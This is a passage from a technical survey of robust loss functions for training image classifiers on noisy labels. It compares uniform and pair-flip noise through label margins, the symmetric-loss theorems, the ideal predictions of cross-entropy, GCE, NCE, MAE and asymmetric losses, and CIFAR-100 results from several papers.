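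The label ratio also matters because some theoretical guarantees depend on it. *Asymmetric Loss Functions for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) covers losses that depend only on the probability given to the label. Such a loss is guaranteed to be asymmetric if the label ratio times r, a number calculated from the loss's formula, is at least 1. With 100 classes, this requires r to be at least 0.04 for 80% uniform noise and at least 0.67 for a 40% pair flip.

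For other losses, the margin is enough. In *Joint Asymmetric Loss for Learning with Noisy Labels*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) modify the squared error by changing the target for the labelled class from 1 to a number a. They derive the smallest a that makes this loss asymmetric, which is 9 for 80% uniform noise on ten classes. Their condition contains the label ratio, but it simplifies to a ≥ 1/margin because the label shares add up to one. The smallest a is therefore 5 for a 40% pair flip and almost the same, 5.2, for 80% uniform noise on 100 classes.

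### A recommended grid

For CIFAR-100 or Tiny-ImageNet, a good full grid has nine training sets: one clean, four with uniform noise at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and four with a pair flip at 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. It supports these comparisons:

| Comparison | What stays the same | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Each loss with CE, clean labels | All labels are correct | The accuracy a loss gives up when there is no noise |
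| Uniform noise at rising rates | Errors spread evenly | The effect of more wrong labels with no strong competitor to the true one |
| Pair flip at rising rates | One wrong label per class | The effect of a single competitor becoming more common |
| Uniform 40% with pair flip 40% | Share of wrong labels | The effect of concentrating the errors |
| Uniform 40% with pair flip 20% | Margin of about 0.6 | The combined effect of the ratio and the share of wrong labels |
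| Uniform 80% with pair flip 40% | Margin of about 0.2 | The same combined effect under heavy noise |

The margin-matched comparisons are harder to interpret than the share-matched one. Going from a 20% pair flip to 40% uniform noise raises the ratio, which should help, but also doubles the number of wrong labels, which should hurt. A loss that does worse under the uniform noise is probably memorising wrong labels, while the single competing label is the more likely cause if it does worse under the pair flip.

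Each test needs several noise rates because a loss's advantage at one rate can disappear at another. In Lemire Paquin and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiments, α-MAE beat CE by 4.6 points under 20% class-dependent noise and by 0.7 points under 30%, but lost by 3.5 points under 40%. Testing only at 20% or only at 40% would therefore lead to opposite conclusions about which loss is more robust to class-dependent noise.

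With three runs per training set, the full grid requires 27 networks for each loss. If that takes too much compute, five training sets are enough for the main comparisons: clean, uniform noise at 40% and 80%, and pair flip at 20% and 40%. These five sets include one pair matched by share and two matched by margin, and require 15 networks per loss.

A mixture of the two kinds of noise is a useful addition. *Which Strategies Matter for Noisy Label Classification?* (2020) combines 20% uniform with 20% class-dependent noise, for a total of 40%. On 100 classes, with a pair flip as the class-dependent part, this gives a margin of about 0.4 and a ratio of about 3. Together with the 40% uniform and 40% class-dependent tests, the mixture gives three levels of concentration at the same share of wrong labels.

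CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so it needs different rates. The margin here is the probability of the correct label minus that of the most likely wrong label. Uniform noise matches the margin of a 20% pair flip at a rate of 36%, and that of a 40% pair flip at 72%. The usual CIFAR-10 flips affect only half the classes, so only those classes have these margins, and the nominal 40% version mislabels 20% of all examples, the same share as 20% uniform noise. Flipping labels from every class to the next one gives all classes the same margin and makes the nominal rate equal the share of wrong labels.

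### The grids in recent papers

Recent papers on robust losses use settings close to these. Wang and colleagues, as well as Hu and Ma, use exactly the nine recommended above. Papers on other methods often test fewer class-dependent rates. *CARE* (2026), which presents a method for noisy datasets with very unequal class sizes, uses two uniform and two class-dependent rates in an additional experiment. *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (2026) uses three uniform rates and one class-dependent rate. The matches below are for 100 classes and assume that the class-dependent noise is a pair flip, as in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

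| Work | Uniform rates | Class-dependent rates | Matched by share | Matched by margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues; Hu and Ma | 20, 40, 60, 80% | 10, 20, 30, 40% | 20%, 40% | 20/10, 40/20, 60/30, 80/40 |
| Lemire Paquin and colleagues | 40, 60, 80% | 20, 30, 40% | 40% | 40/20, 60/30, 80/40 |
| *CARE* | 40, 60% | 20, 40% | 40% | 40/20 |
| *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* | 20, 50, 80% | 40% | none | 80/40 |

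*CARE* describes pair-flip noise as more challenging than uniform noise, but its results support this only when both types mislabel the same share of examples. Without the new method, accuracy was 70.8% under 40% uniform noise and 67.0% under a 40% pair flip. Accuracy was 77.9% under a 20% pair flip, which would have the same margin as the 40% uniform noise if the classes were equally large.

Testing class-dependent noise only at 40% is an older practice. *DivideMix* (2020), which introduced a method for separating correct from wrong labels, trained on CIFAR-10 at that rate and found that networks overfit the noise within the first few epochs. Feng and colleagues also test class-dependent noise only at 40%, and only on CIFAR-10, but they test uniform noise at 20%, 50%, 80% and 90%. Results at a single rate can't show whether a method fails under all class-dependent noise or only when the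 margin is small.

Uniform noise at 50% is awkward to match with a pair flip. *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* (2026) includes pair flips at 20% and 40% and uniform noise at 50%. On CIFAR-100, that uniform noise has the same margin as a 25% pair flip. We can't match the two by share of wrong labels, because a 50% pair flip leaves no margin. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) includes clean data, uniform noise at 20% and 60%, a class-dependent test, and sets of human labels with 9.0% to 40.2% errors. Even the worst of these human-labelled sets has about half as many wrong labels as the 80% uniform test.

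## Working out from its formula how a loss will respond

Take many pictures of bears, and let w(k) be the share of them with the label k. These shares are the "bear" row of the transition matrix. If a network gives every one of these pictures the same probabilities p, its average loss on them is

w(1)·L(p, 1) + … + w(K)·L(p, K)

where L(p, k) is the loss when the label is k. The ideal prediction is the p that makes this sum as small as possible. It describes a network with unlimited data and no limits on what it can learn. A real network may end up somewhere else, so the loss's gradient matters too, because it determines how strongly each label changes the network during training.

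### The theorem for uniform noise

Ghosh and colleagues proved that every symmetric loss is noise-tolerant under uniform noise if the noise rate is below (K − 1)/K. Let R be a classifier's average loss over the true labels (its clean risk) and R(η) its average loss over the noisy labels (its noisy risk). The proof takes four steps.

1. A picture keeps its true label y with probability 1 − η and gets each wrong label with probability η/(K − 1). So R(η) is the average of (1 − η)·L(p, y) + η/(K − 1) · [sum of L(p, i) over all wrong labels i].
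2. The loss is symmetric, so its values over all K labels add up to a constant C. The sum in brackets is therefore C − L(p, y).
3. Averaging over all pictures gives R(η) = (1 − η)·R + η/(K − 1) · (C − R).
4. Collecting the terms in R gives R(η) = ηC/(K − 1) + [1 − ηK/(K − 1)]·R.

The first term is the same for every classifier. The bracket in front of R is the label margin for uniform noise, which is positive when the noise rate is below the limit. The noisy risk is therefore a constant plus a positive multiple of the clean risk, and the same classifier minimises both.

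In the four-class example, the cat picture's MAE for the true label is 0.39. At 30% uniform noise the constant is 0.3 and the margin is 0.6, so the average loss over noisy labels should be 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.39 = 0.53. Averaging the four MAE values directly, weighted by the probability of each noisy label, gives the same number.

The proof assumes nothing about the pictures and doesn't require the best classifier to be a good one. However, it compares averages over the whole distribution of noisy labels, and a training set contains only one fixed label per picture. Ghosh and colleagues add a result for finite samples. If a classifier's excess error on noisy data is ε, its excess error on clean data is at most ε divided by the margin. With 80% uniform noise on 100 classes, that bound is 5.2ε. This result requires a family of classifiers with limited flexibility, so it helps little with networks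 that can fit random labels.

For a loss that isn't symmetric, the same steps leave an extra term:

R(η) = margin × R + η/(K − 1) × average of S(p)

S(p) is the loss summed over all K labels. For CE, S(p) is smallest when every class has the same probability, and it grows without limit as any probability approaches zero. Uniform noise therefore acts on CE like a penalty for confident predictions. Squared error is the sum of squared differences between the probabilities and a target of 1 for the label and 0 for every other class. It has the same kind of penalty, but a milder one, because its S(p) always lies between K − 1 and 2K − 2.

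### The theorem for class-dependent noise

For class-dependent noise, Ghosh and colleagues need more conditions. Write η(y) for the noise rate of class y and η(y, i) for the probability that its pictures get the wrong label i. A symmetric loss is noise-tolerant if:

- every wrong label is less common than the true one, so that η(y, i) < 1 − η(y);
- every value of the loss lies between 0 and C/(K − 1);
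- the best classifier has a clean risk of exactly zero.

The proof starts as before, but it replaces the loss on the true label instead of the losses on the wrong ones.

1. R(η) is the average of (1 − η(y))·L(p, y) + [sum of η(y, i)·L(p, i) over all wrong labels i].
2. By symmetry, L(p, y) is C minus the sum of the losses on the wrong labels.
3. Substituting gives R(η) = average of (1 − η(y))·C − [sum of (1 − η(y) − η(y, i))·L(p, i) over all wrong labels i].
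4. The factor 1 − η(y) − η(y, i) is the true label's lead over label i, which is positive. A classifier therefore lowers its noisy risk by having larger losses on the wrong labels.
5. A classifier with zero clean risk has L(p, y) = 0 on every picture, so its losses on the K − 1 wrong labels add up to C. None of them can exceed C/(K − 1), so each must equal it. They are all at their maximum, and no other classifier can have a lower noisy risk.

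The two kinds of noise have different effects at step 4. Under uniform noise, the true label is more probable than every wrong label by the same margin, so only the total of the wrong-label losses matters, and symmetry fixes that total. With a 40% pair flip from "bear" to "leopard", the margin is 0.2 over "leopard" and 0.6 over every other label. Loss on "leopard" therefore counts a third as much as loss on "wolf", and a classifier can lower its noisy risk by having less loss on "leopard" and more on "wolf". The upper bound on the loss rules this out only when a perfect classifier is available.

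MAE meets the bound, and it still goes wrong if the network can't be perfect. Suppose that a network can give a group of bear pictures only one of these two predictions:

| Prediction | MAE, true labels | MAE, 40% uniform noise | MAE, 40% pair flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| bear 0.5, leopard 0.1, other classes 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| bear 0.4, leopard 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.52 |

With true labels or uniform noise on 100 classes, the upper prediction, which is correct, has the smaller loss. With the pair flip, the lower prediction has the smaller loss, and the network classifies the bears as leopards. A similar comparison applies to a network that can distinguish bears and leopards from trucks but not yet from each other.

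Ghosh and colleagues call the zero-risk condition restrictive, though they found that symmetric losses did well without it. They also prove an intermediate result for noise whose rate varies from picture to picture while the wrong labels stay evenly spread. If the best clean risk is ρ, the classifier with the lowest noisy risk has a clean risk of at most ρ divided by the smallest margin. Their theorem for concentrated errors gives no such bound when the best clean risk is above zero.

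### Which symmetric losses meet the bound

MAE, written as 1 − p(y), adds up to C = K − 1 over the K labels. The bound C/(K − 1) is therefore 1, which MAE never exceeds.

The unhinged loss fails. Lemire Paquin and colleagues define it from the raw scores, before softmax:

unhinged = −z(y) + [z(1) + … + z(K)]/K

The unhinged loss is symmetric because its values over all the labels add up to zero for any scores, so the theorem for uniform noise covers it. But it can be arbitrarily large or small, so adding a constant can't keep it between 0 and C/(K − 1). (Some papers use the name "unhinged" for MAE, which is a different loss when the network has a softmax layer.) The ideal prediction can still be right when a loss fails this bound. If the score vector has a fixed length, the ideal scores are proportional to w(k) − 1/K. After a 40% pair flip on 100 classes, that is 0.59 for "bear", 0.39 for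 "leopard" and −0.01 for everything else. "Bear" still comes first, although "leopard" is close behind. Under 40% uniform noise, no wrong label scores above zero.

Normalised cross-entropy (NCE) is the most interesting case. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Normalized Loss Functions for Deep Learning with Noisy Labels*, showed that dividing any loss by its total over all labels makes it symmetric. For CE this gives

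NCE = log p(y) / [log p(1) + … + log p(K)]

The values add up to 1, so the bound is 1/(K − 1). NCE does not satisfy this condition, although Ma and colleagues write that a typical loss easily can. With three classes and probabilities of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, NCE for the third label is 0.77, above the bound of 0.5.

The violation changes the ideal prediction. Suppose there are 100 classes, no probability can fall below 0.0000001, and a pair flip labels 40% of bear pictures "leopard". For these pictures, a fully confident "bear" prediction has an average NCE of 0.0040, and giving "bear" 0.6 and "leopard" 0.4 lowers it to 0.0004. The 98 classes that never appear as labels make the denominator large and almost constant, so NCE behaves like ordinary CE between the remaining two. Normalising CE makes it tolerant of uniform noise but barely changes its ideal prediction under a pair flip.

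Ye, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Active Negative Loss*, built a loss that does meet the bound. They turn CE upside down before normalising it:

NNCE = 1 − [A + log p(y)] / [sum of A + log p(k) over all labels k]

The constant A is the largest value CE can take, about 16.1 if probabilities can go no lower than 0.0000001. Normalised negative cross-entropy (NNCE) lies between 0 and 1 and, like MAE, adds up to K − 1 over the K possible labels. A fully confident correct prediction has an NNCE of zero.

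### What cross-entropy learns from noisy labels

CE isn't symmetric, but its ideal prediction still ranks the true class first whenever the label margin is positive. The average CE is smallest when w(k)/p(k) is the same for every label, which means that p equals w, so the ideal prediction matches the label shares. After a 40% pair flip, it gives "bear" 0.6 and "leopard" 0.4. With 80% uniform noise on 100 classes, it gives "bear" 0.2 and each other class 0.008.

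Olmin and Lindsten (2022), in *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels*, prove this for evenly spread errors, including on ambiguous pictures. They also show it in a small experiment with two classes arranged in circles. A network trained with 20% of labels flipped, and stopped early, reached 98.4% accuracy on clean test data, compared with 99.2% for a network trained without noise. The noise mostly made the first network's predicted probabilities less certain.

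CE's problem therefore comes from the finite training set. The ideal prediction averages over many similar pictures, but a large network can instead bring its training loss close to zero by memorising each picture's label, as in Baygorrea and Gomes' MNIST experiments.

Memorising every label would bring MAE to zero too. The theorems don't rule this out, because they concern the average over the whole distribution. Olmin and Lindsten make the same point and find that networks trained with robust losses can overfit as well. Under uniform noise, the ideal predictions for CE and MAE have the same top class, so the large differences in accuracy between them have to come from training.

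### Generalised cross-entropy

Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, connect CE and MAE through a parameter q between 0 and 1:

GCE = (1 − p(y)^q) / q

At q = 1, GCE is MAE. As q approaches zero, p^q is approximately 1 + q·log p, so GCE becomes CE. A common setting is q = 0.7.

To find the ideal prediction, minimise the sum of w(k)·(1 − p(k)^q)/q while keeping the probabilities' total at 1. At the minimum, moving a little probability from one class to another must make no difference, so w(k)·p(k)^(q − 1) is the same for every class. Solving for p(k) gives

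p(k) proportional to w(k)^(1/(1 − q))

With q = 0.7, the exponent is 3.33. GCE raises the label shares to this power and rescales them to sum to 1, which increases the most common label's lead. The effect is stronger when the ratio of that label's share to each other label's share is larger. For 80% uniform noise on 100 classes, the ratio of 24.75 becomes about 44,000, so the true class gets a probability of 0.998 even with 99 other classes. For a 40% pair flip, the ratio of 1.5 becomes only 3.9, and the true class gets 3.9/4.9, or 0.79.

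| Noise | CE | GCE, q = 0.7 | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform 40%, 100 classes | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Uniform 80%, 100 classes | 0.20 | 0.998 | 1 |
| Uniform 80%, 10 classes | 0.20 | 0.62 | 1 |
| Pair flip 20% | 0.80 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Pair flip 30% | 0.70 | 0.94 | 1 |
| Pair flip 40% | 0.60 | 0.79 | 1 |

*Ideal probability of the true class*

Zhang and Sabuncu reach a similar conclusion for uniform noise in a different way. They show that GCE's total over all labels lies between (K − K^(1 − q))/q and (K − 1)/q. With 100 classes and q = 0.7, that is between 137.2 and 141.4, so GCE is almost symmetric. They derive from this that 40% uniform noise can raise the clean risk by at most 0.03, whereas a single loss can be as large as 1.43. Their result for class-dependent noise is weaker. It holds only if the best classifier has zero clean risk, and even then it limits only the difference in noisy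 risk.

The gradient shows how strongly each label affects training. GCE's gradient is CE's multiplied by p(y)^q, and MAE's is CE's multiplied by p(y), so both losses give less weight to labels that the network assigns a low probability. With q = 0.7, a random wrong label with a probability of 0.01 gets a weight of about 0.01^0.7 = 0.04, so it has little effect under GCE. A more plausible wrong label, with a probability of 0.4, gets a weight of 0.53. Uniform noise produces mostly low-probability labels, while a pair flip between similar classes produces plausible ones. The weight of these plausible labels increases as the network learns the flip.

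The same weighting makes it harder to undo a mistake. Imagine that the network has started to give bear pictures probabilities of 0.1 for "bear" and 0.9 for "leopard". Averaged over all their noisy labels, the push on the "bear" score is:

| Loss | 40% uniform noise, 100 classes | 40% pair flip |
|---|---|---|
| CE | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| GCE, q = 0.7 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| MAE | 0.05 | 0.02 |

All the numbers are positive, so every loss moves the network back towards "bear". CE pushes equally hard under both kinds of noise because its push is the label share minus the current probability, 0.6 − 0.1. For MAE, the push is 0.1 × 0.9 times the label margin, so concentrating the errors cuts it to a third. This is a plausible reason why, in Hu and Ma's experiments, CE's accuracy followed the share of wrong labels while NCE+AUL's followed the margin at moderate noise rates. It can't be the whole explanation,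 since the absolute size of the push also depends on the learning rate.

### Combined and symmetrised losses

Symmetric losses tend to learn slowly, so most newer robust losses add two together or mix one with CE. Many of these use reverse cross-entropy (RCE), which swaps the roles of prediction and label in the CE formula. The swapped formula takes the logarithm of zero, which Ma and colleagues replace with −4, so RCE becomes 4·(1 − p(y)), or four times MAE.

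Symmetric cross-entropy (SCE) is α·CE + β·RCE, where α and β are weights that the experimenter chooses.

Ma and colleagues propose combining an "active" loss with a "passive" one. An active loss, such as CE or NCE, explicitly raises only the label's probability, while a passive loss, such as MAE or RCE, also explicitly lowers the other classes' probabilities. NCE+RCE is α·NCE + β·RCE, with α = 10 and β = 0.1 on CIFAR-100. Ye and colleagues keep NCE but replace the passive part with NNCE. Their active negative loss, ANL-CE, is α·NCE + β·NNCE.

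NCE+AUL instead adds the asymmetric unhinged loss, which *Asymmetric Loss Functions for Learning with Noisy Labels* defines as

AUL = [(a − p(y))^b − (a − 1)^b] / b

with a above 1 and b above 0. At b = 1 it is MAE.

Lemire Paquin and colleagues make losses symmetric by subtraction. They take any loss and subtract its average over all labels, so that the total is always zero. Applied to CE, this gives the unhinged loss. Applied to GCE, it gives symmetrised GCE:

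SGCE = [average of p(k)^q over all labels k − p(y)^q] / q

Their other new loss, α-MAE, mixes the unhinged loss with MAE:

α-MAE = (1 − α)·unhinged + α·K·(1 − p(y))

For α below 1, the unhinged part keeps falling as the scores grow, so something else, such as weight decay (a penalty on large network weights), has to keep the scores finite. For that reason, α-MAE has no ideal prediction of its own. Those of the other losses follow from their formulas:

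| Loss | Symmetric | Meets the class-dependent bound | Uniform 40% | Pair flip 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CE | no | no | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| GCE, q = 0.7 | no | no | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| SGCE, q = 0.7 | yes | no | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| NCE | yes | no | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| NCE+RCE, weights 10 and 0.1 | yes | no | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| ANL-CE, equal weights | yes | no | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| NNCE | yes | yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| MAE | yes | yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |

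*The last two columns give the ideal probability of the true class with 100 classes; for losses that contain NCE or NNCE, probabilities stop at 0.0000001*

Symmetry alone does little against concentrated errors. SGCE, the symmetric version of GCE, guarantees full confidence under uniform noise, but with a 40% pair flip its ideal probability is only 0.80, compared with 0.79 for GCE. Combining losses helps more. The small amount of RCE in NCE+RCE raises the ideal probability from 0.60 to 0.97.

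Still, every loss in the table ranks the true class first after a 40% pair flip, so none of these formulas implies that a network with unlimited data should mistake a clear picture of a bear for a leopard. If a robust loss does worse than CE at this noise rate, the cause must be training or pictures that the network can't tell apart.

### Asymmetric losses

A loss is asymmetric for given label shares if predicting the most common label with full confidence minimises the average loss. *Asymmetric Loss Functions for Learning with Noisy Labels* proves that such a loss is noise-tolerant whenever the true label is the most common one. The proof also assumes that a single network can minimise the loss on every picture at once. This assumption serves much the same purpose as Ghosh and colleagues' zero-risk condition and is just as hard to meet in practice.

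The paper also states that every symmetric loss is asymmetric. This holds for MAE but not for NCE, because the paper's definition of a loss requires that only full confidence in the label minimises it. NCE for the label "bear" also approaches zero when "bear" has a probability of just 0.5, if the probability of some third class approaches zero. The guarantee therefore doesn't automatically extend to combinations such as NCE+AUL.

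The joint asymmetric loss (JAL) of Wang and colleagues shows how the condition depends on the noise. It combines NCE, or a close variant, with asymmetric mean squared error (AMSE), the modified squared error with target a. Multiplied by K, the average AMSE over the noisy labels is

a² − 2a·[w(1)p(1) + … + w(K)p(K)] + [p(1)² + … + p(K)²]

The middle term lowers the loss when probability is on common labels, and the last term raises it when probability is concentrated. At the minimum, the probabilities of the two most likely classes differ by a × the label margin, up to a limit of 1. The difference reaches 1 when a ≥ 1/margin, which is why that condition gives full confidence in the true class. With ordinary squared error, a is 1 and the ideal prediction matches the label shares, as for CE.

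Most other asymmetric losses depend on the label ratio instead. *Variation-Bounded Loss for Noise-Tolerant Learning* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple test for any loss that depends only on p(y). The test uses the loss's variation ratio, which is its steepest slope divided by its flattest slope as p(y) runs from 0 to 1. MAE is a straight line, so its ratio is 1. CE, and GCE with any q below 1, have infinite ratios because their slopes grow without limit as p(y) approaches 0.

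A loss is asymmetric if its variation ratio is no larger than the label ratio. Moving a little probability from the wrong label to the true one lowers the loss on the true label by w(true) times the slope there and raises the loss on the wrong label by w(wrong) times the slope there. After a 40% pair flip, the true label is 1.5 times as common as the wrong one, so if no slope is more than 1.5 times any other, the move never increases the average loss.

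The same test gives the permitted settings for several losses:

| Loss | Formula | Uniform 80%, 10 classes | Uniform 80%, 100 classes | Pair flip 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMSE | squared error with target a | a ≥ 9 | a ≥ 5.2 | a ≥ 5 |
| AUL, b = 2 | [(a − p)² − (a − 1)²]/2 | a ≥ 1.8 | a ≥ 1.04 | a ≥ 3 |
| Asymmetric GCE (AGCE), q = 0.5 | [(a + 1)^q − (a + p)^q]/q | a ≥ 0.25 | a ≥ 0.002 | a ≥ 0.8 |
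| Asymmetric exponential loss | exp(−p/a) | a ≥ 1.23 | a ≥ 0.31 | a ≥ 2.47 |
| Variation cross-entropy | −log(p + a) | a ≥ 0.8 | a ≥ 0.04 | a ≥ 2 |

*AMSE follows the margin rule above; p stands for p(y)*

A setting tuned for one of these losses on 80% uniform noise with 100 classes could easily give no guarantee for a 40% pair flip. Variation cross-entropy with a = 0.1, for example, meets the condition for the uniform noise but falls far short of the one for the pair flip. Meeting the condition doesn't ensure good results. On CIFAR-10 with 80% uniform noise, AGCE with q = 0.5 should work from a = 0.25 upwards, but in the 2021 paper's experiments it still overfitted at 0.3 and became robust only gradually as a increased. Larger values also made the network fit the data less well.

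The variation-bounded paper also limits how much noise can raise the clean risk. With each loss scaled so that its flattest slope is 1, the limit is a constant times the amount by which the variation ratio exceeds 1. On 100 classes, this constant is 0.007 for 40% uniform noise, 0.04 for 80% uniform noise and 4 for a 40% pair flip. At 40% noise, the limit is therefore almost 600 times looser for the pair flip than for uniform noise, though it describes the worst case and doesn't predict the actual increase.

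### The early results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

The first sign of the split is in Ghosh and colleagues' 2017 results for squared error on MNIST:

| Loss | No noise | Uniform 60% | Class-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CE | 99.4% | 58.9% | 57.8% |
| Squared error | 99.2% | 97.7% | 85.1% |
| MAE | 99.2% | 98.0% | 97.1% |

Under uniform noise, squared error was almost as good as MAE. Under class-dependent noise, it fell 12 points behind MAE, although its results there varied a lot (standard deviation 4.7 points over six runs). Both results fit the formulas. Squared error is bounded, which limits the effect of evenly spread errors, but the prediction that minimizes it matches the label proportions, so it doesn't protect against one common wrong label.

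The class-dependent noise came from random matrices, so it has no single rate to compare with the 60%. The pattern also doesn't hold on every dataset. On RCV1, a collection of news articles in 50 categories, squared error was slightly ahead of MAE at 60% uniform noise (86.8% to 86.4%) and behind it under class-dependent noise (83.2% to 85.9%). On CIFAR-10, the two losses were within about a point of each other under both kinds of noise.

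The 2021 paper on asymmetric losses offers a clearer test, since it ran more losses at a nominal 40% of each kind:

| Loss | MNIST, uniform | MNIST, class-dependent | CIFAR-10, uniform | CIFAR-10, class-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CE | 74.0% | 82.3% | 58.3% | 74.7% |
| GCE | 97.2% | 81.5% | 82.7% | 74.3% |
| NCE | 98.3% | 94.2% | 69.5% | 65.7% |
| AUL | 98.9% | 98.6% | 85.6% | 56.3% |
| NCE+RCE | 98.5% | 90.5% | 85.8% | 79.3% |

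On MNIST, GCE and AUL behave much as their formulas suggest. GCE leads CE by 23 points under uniform noise but has no lead under class-dependent noise, while AUL, which can satisfy the asymmetric condition at both settings, loses little accuracy under either type of noise. In Ma and colleagues' MNIST runs, GCE did slightly better under class-dependent noise, scoring 88.6% to CE's 85.7%, but that gap is about as large as the variation between runs. NCE does better than its ideal prediction would suggest, perhaps because it learns too slowly to reach that prediction.

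On CIFAR-10, the theoretical guarantees do not reliably predict accuracy. AUL scored 84.9% at 30% class-dependent noise, more than five points above CE, but fell to 56.3% at 40% noise, 18 points below CE. In Wang and colleagues' JAL experiments, also at 40% noise, MAE reached only 57.9% even though it meets every condition on the loss itself. NCE, which breaks the bound, reached 65.3% in the same experiments, and NCE+RCE reached 77.9%. The 2021 paper attributes AUL's drop to underfitting and notes that the asymmetric losses were tuned only to a limited extent.

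## Running both tests on CIFAR-100 and reading the rankings

Hu and Ma compared 17 losses on CIFAR-100, and Lemire Paquin and colleagues compared ten. Both groups used ResNet-34, a 34-layer network for recognising images, and averaged three runs at every setting. Hu and Ma tested each loss with clean labels and with four rates of each kind of noise, so their comparison required training 459 networks.

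For their main comparison, Lemire Paquin and colleagues trained each network for 200 epochs in batches of 128 images. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, started at 0.1 and fell to zero along a cosine curve. Wang and colleagues' JAL paper, which Hu and Ma followed in choosing their network, used the same number of epochs, batch size and learning-rate curve as Lemire Paquin and colleagues. The clearest difference between the two setups is that Lemire Paquin and colleagues chose the strength of weight decay separately for each loss, while Wang and colleagues list a single value for CIFAR-100.

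### Gains over cross-entropy

The first row below gives CE's accuracy in Hu and Ma's experiments. The other rows give each loss's accuracy minus CE's, in percentage points.

| Loss | No noise | Uniform 20% | Uniform 40% | Uniform 60% | Uniform 80% | Class-dep. 10% | Class-dep. 20% | Class-dep. 30% | Class-dep. 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CE (accuracy) | 71.4% | 57.0% | 40.0% | 23.0% | 7.8% | 63.6% | 58.4% | 50.4% | 41.8% |
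| SCE | −0.9 | −0.6 | −1.3 | −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.9 | −0.8 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| GCE | −6.9 | +5.3 | +17.5 | +23.1 | +13.0 | +0.5 | +2.6 | +3.5 | +0.1 |
| NCE+AUL | −1.8 | +8.1 | +16.7 | +15.9 | +5.4 | +2.5 | −0.5 | −2.1 | −3.0 |
| NCE+RCE | −3.5 | +7.7 | +18.1 | +24.0 | +17.8 | +2.5 | +4.5 | +5.7 | +0.3 |
| NCE+AGCE | −2.4 | +8.2 | +19.5 | +24.7 | +17.5 | +3.4 | +5.7 | +6.5 | +2.6 |
| CEε+MAE | −1.5 | +8.4 | +19.3 | +26.2 | +18.6 | +3.3 | +4.5 | +8.9 | +9.2 |
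| ANL-CE | −1.1 | +10.3 | +21.8 | +29.0 | +20.5 | +5.0 | +7.6 | +9.7 | +3.7 |
| JAL-CE | −0.8 | +11.2 | +24.3 | +33.3 | +15.1 | +5.5 | +9.2 | +14.3 | +14.9 |
| BEF | +0.5 | +12.5 | +24.6 | +33.5 | +25.0 | +7.0 | +11.0 | +16.8 | +17.4 |
| BQF | 0.0 | +12.2 | +24.6 | +34.0 | +22.1 | +6.5 | +10.5 | +16.3 | +18.5 |

NCE+AGCE combines NCE with asymmetric GCE. CEε+MAE combines MAE with a version of CE that first moves the network's probabilities towards full confidence in one class. BEF and BQF are Hu and Ma's own losses. Each has one part that scores the classes separately and another that compares the labelled class with every other class, one pair at a time.

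Under 40% uniform noise, GCE scored 57.5% and CE scored 40.0%, but under 40% class-dependent noise they nearly tied, at 41.9% and 41.8%. NCE+AUL beat CE by 16.7 points under uniform noise and trailed it by 3.0 under class-dependent noise.

Some losses instead trail a competitor under uniform noise and lead it under class-dependent noise. JAL-CE scored 22.9% to NCE+RCE's 25.6% under 80% uniform noise, but 56.7% to its 42.1% under 40% class-dependent noise. CEε+MAE was behind ANL-CE at every uniform rate and at class-dependent rates up to 30%, but led by more than five points at 40% class-dependent noise.

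BEF and BQF had the two highest scores in every noisy setting. Their gains at 40% class-dependent noise were as large as GCE's at 40% uniform noise, so concentrated errors don't rule out a large improvement. However, the paper proposes both losses, so results from another group would be stronger evidence.

Lemire Paquin and colleagues found more reversals in their main comparison:

| Loss | No noise | Uniform 40% | Uniform 60% | Uniform 80% | Class-dep. 20% | Class-dep. 30% | Class-dep. 40% |
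|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CE (accuracy) | 77.3% | 47.8% | 29.0% | 14.7% | 63.7% | 55.4% | 45.5% |
| GCE | −15.9 | +8.7 | +17.3 | +6.7 | −8.4 | −7.3 | −5.3 |
| NCE+RCE | −9.0 | +10.2 | +17.2 | +10.9 | −0.9 | +0.3 | −3.0 |
| NCE+AGCE | −8.6 | +12.0 | +18.9 | +9.4 | +0.4 | +1.0 | −0.6 |
| ANL-CE | −6.6 | +14.1 | +22.5 | +13.3 | +2.6 | +4.4 | −0.1 |
| Unhinged | −2.6 | +12.2 | +15.5 | +6.2 | −4.6 | −5.2 | −2.9 |
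| SGCE | −2.6 | +15.7 | +21.2 | +16.8 | −3.3 | −6.3 | −4.4 |
| α-MAE | −3.3 | +18.2 | +27.4 | +15.2 | +4.6 | +0.7 | −3.5 |

With this learning-rate schedule, three losses (SGCE, the unhinged loss and GCE) beat CE at every uniform noise rate but did worse than CE at every class-dependent rate. At 40% class-dependent noise, no loss in this comparison beat CE, and only ANL-CE matched it.

### How much depends on the baseline

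Four papers report some of the same comparisons. Each cell below gives a loss's gain over CE, first under 40% uniform noise and then under 40% class-dependent noise.

| Loss | Hu and Ma | Wang and colleagues, JAL | Wang and colleagues, variation-bounded | Lemire Paquin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCE | +17.5, +0.1 | +17.7, −0.6 | +20.0, +0.4 | +8.7, −5.3 |
| NCE+RCE | +18.1, +0.3 | +18.8, 0.0 | +20.3, +0.8 | +10.2, −3.0 |
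| NCE+AGCE | +19.5, +2.6 | +19.7, +3.1 | +21.4, +3.4 | +12.0, −0.6 |
| ANL-CE | +21.8, +3.7 | +21.9, +4.2 | +23.7, +4.4 | +14.1, −0.1 |
| NCE+AUL | +16.7, −3.0 | +16.7, −3.1 | – | – |

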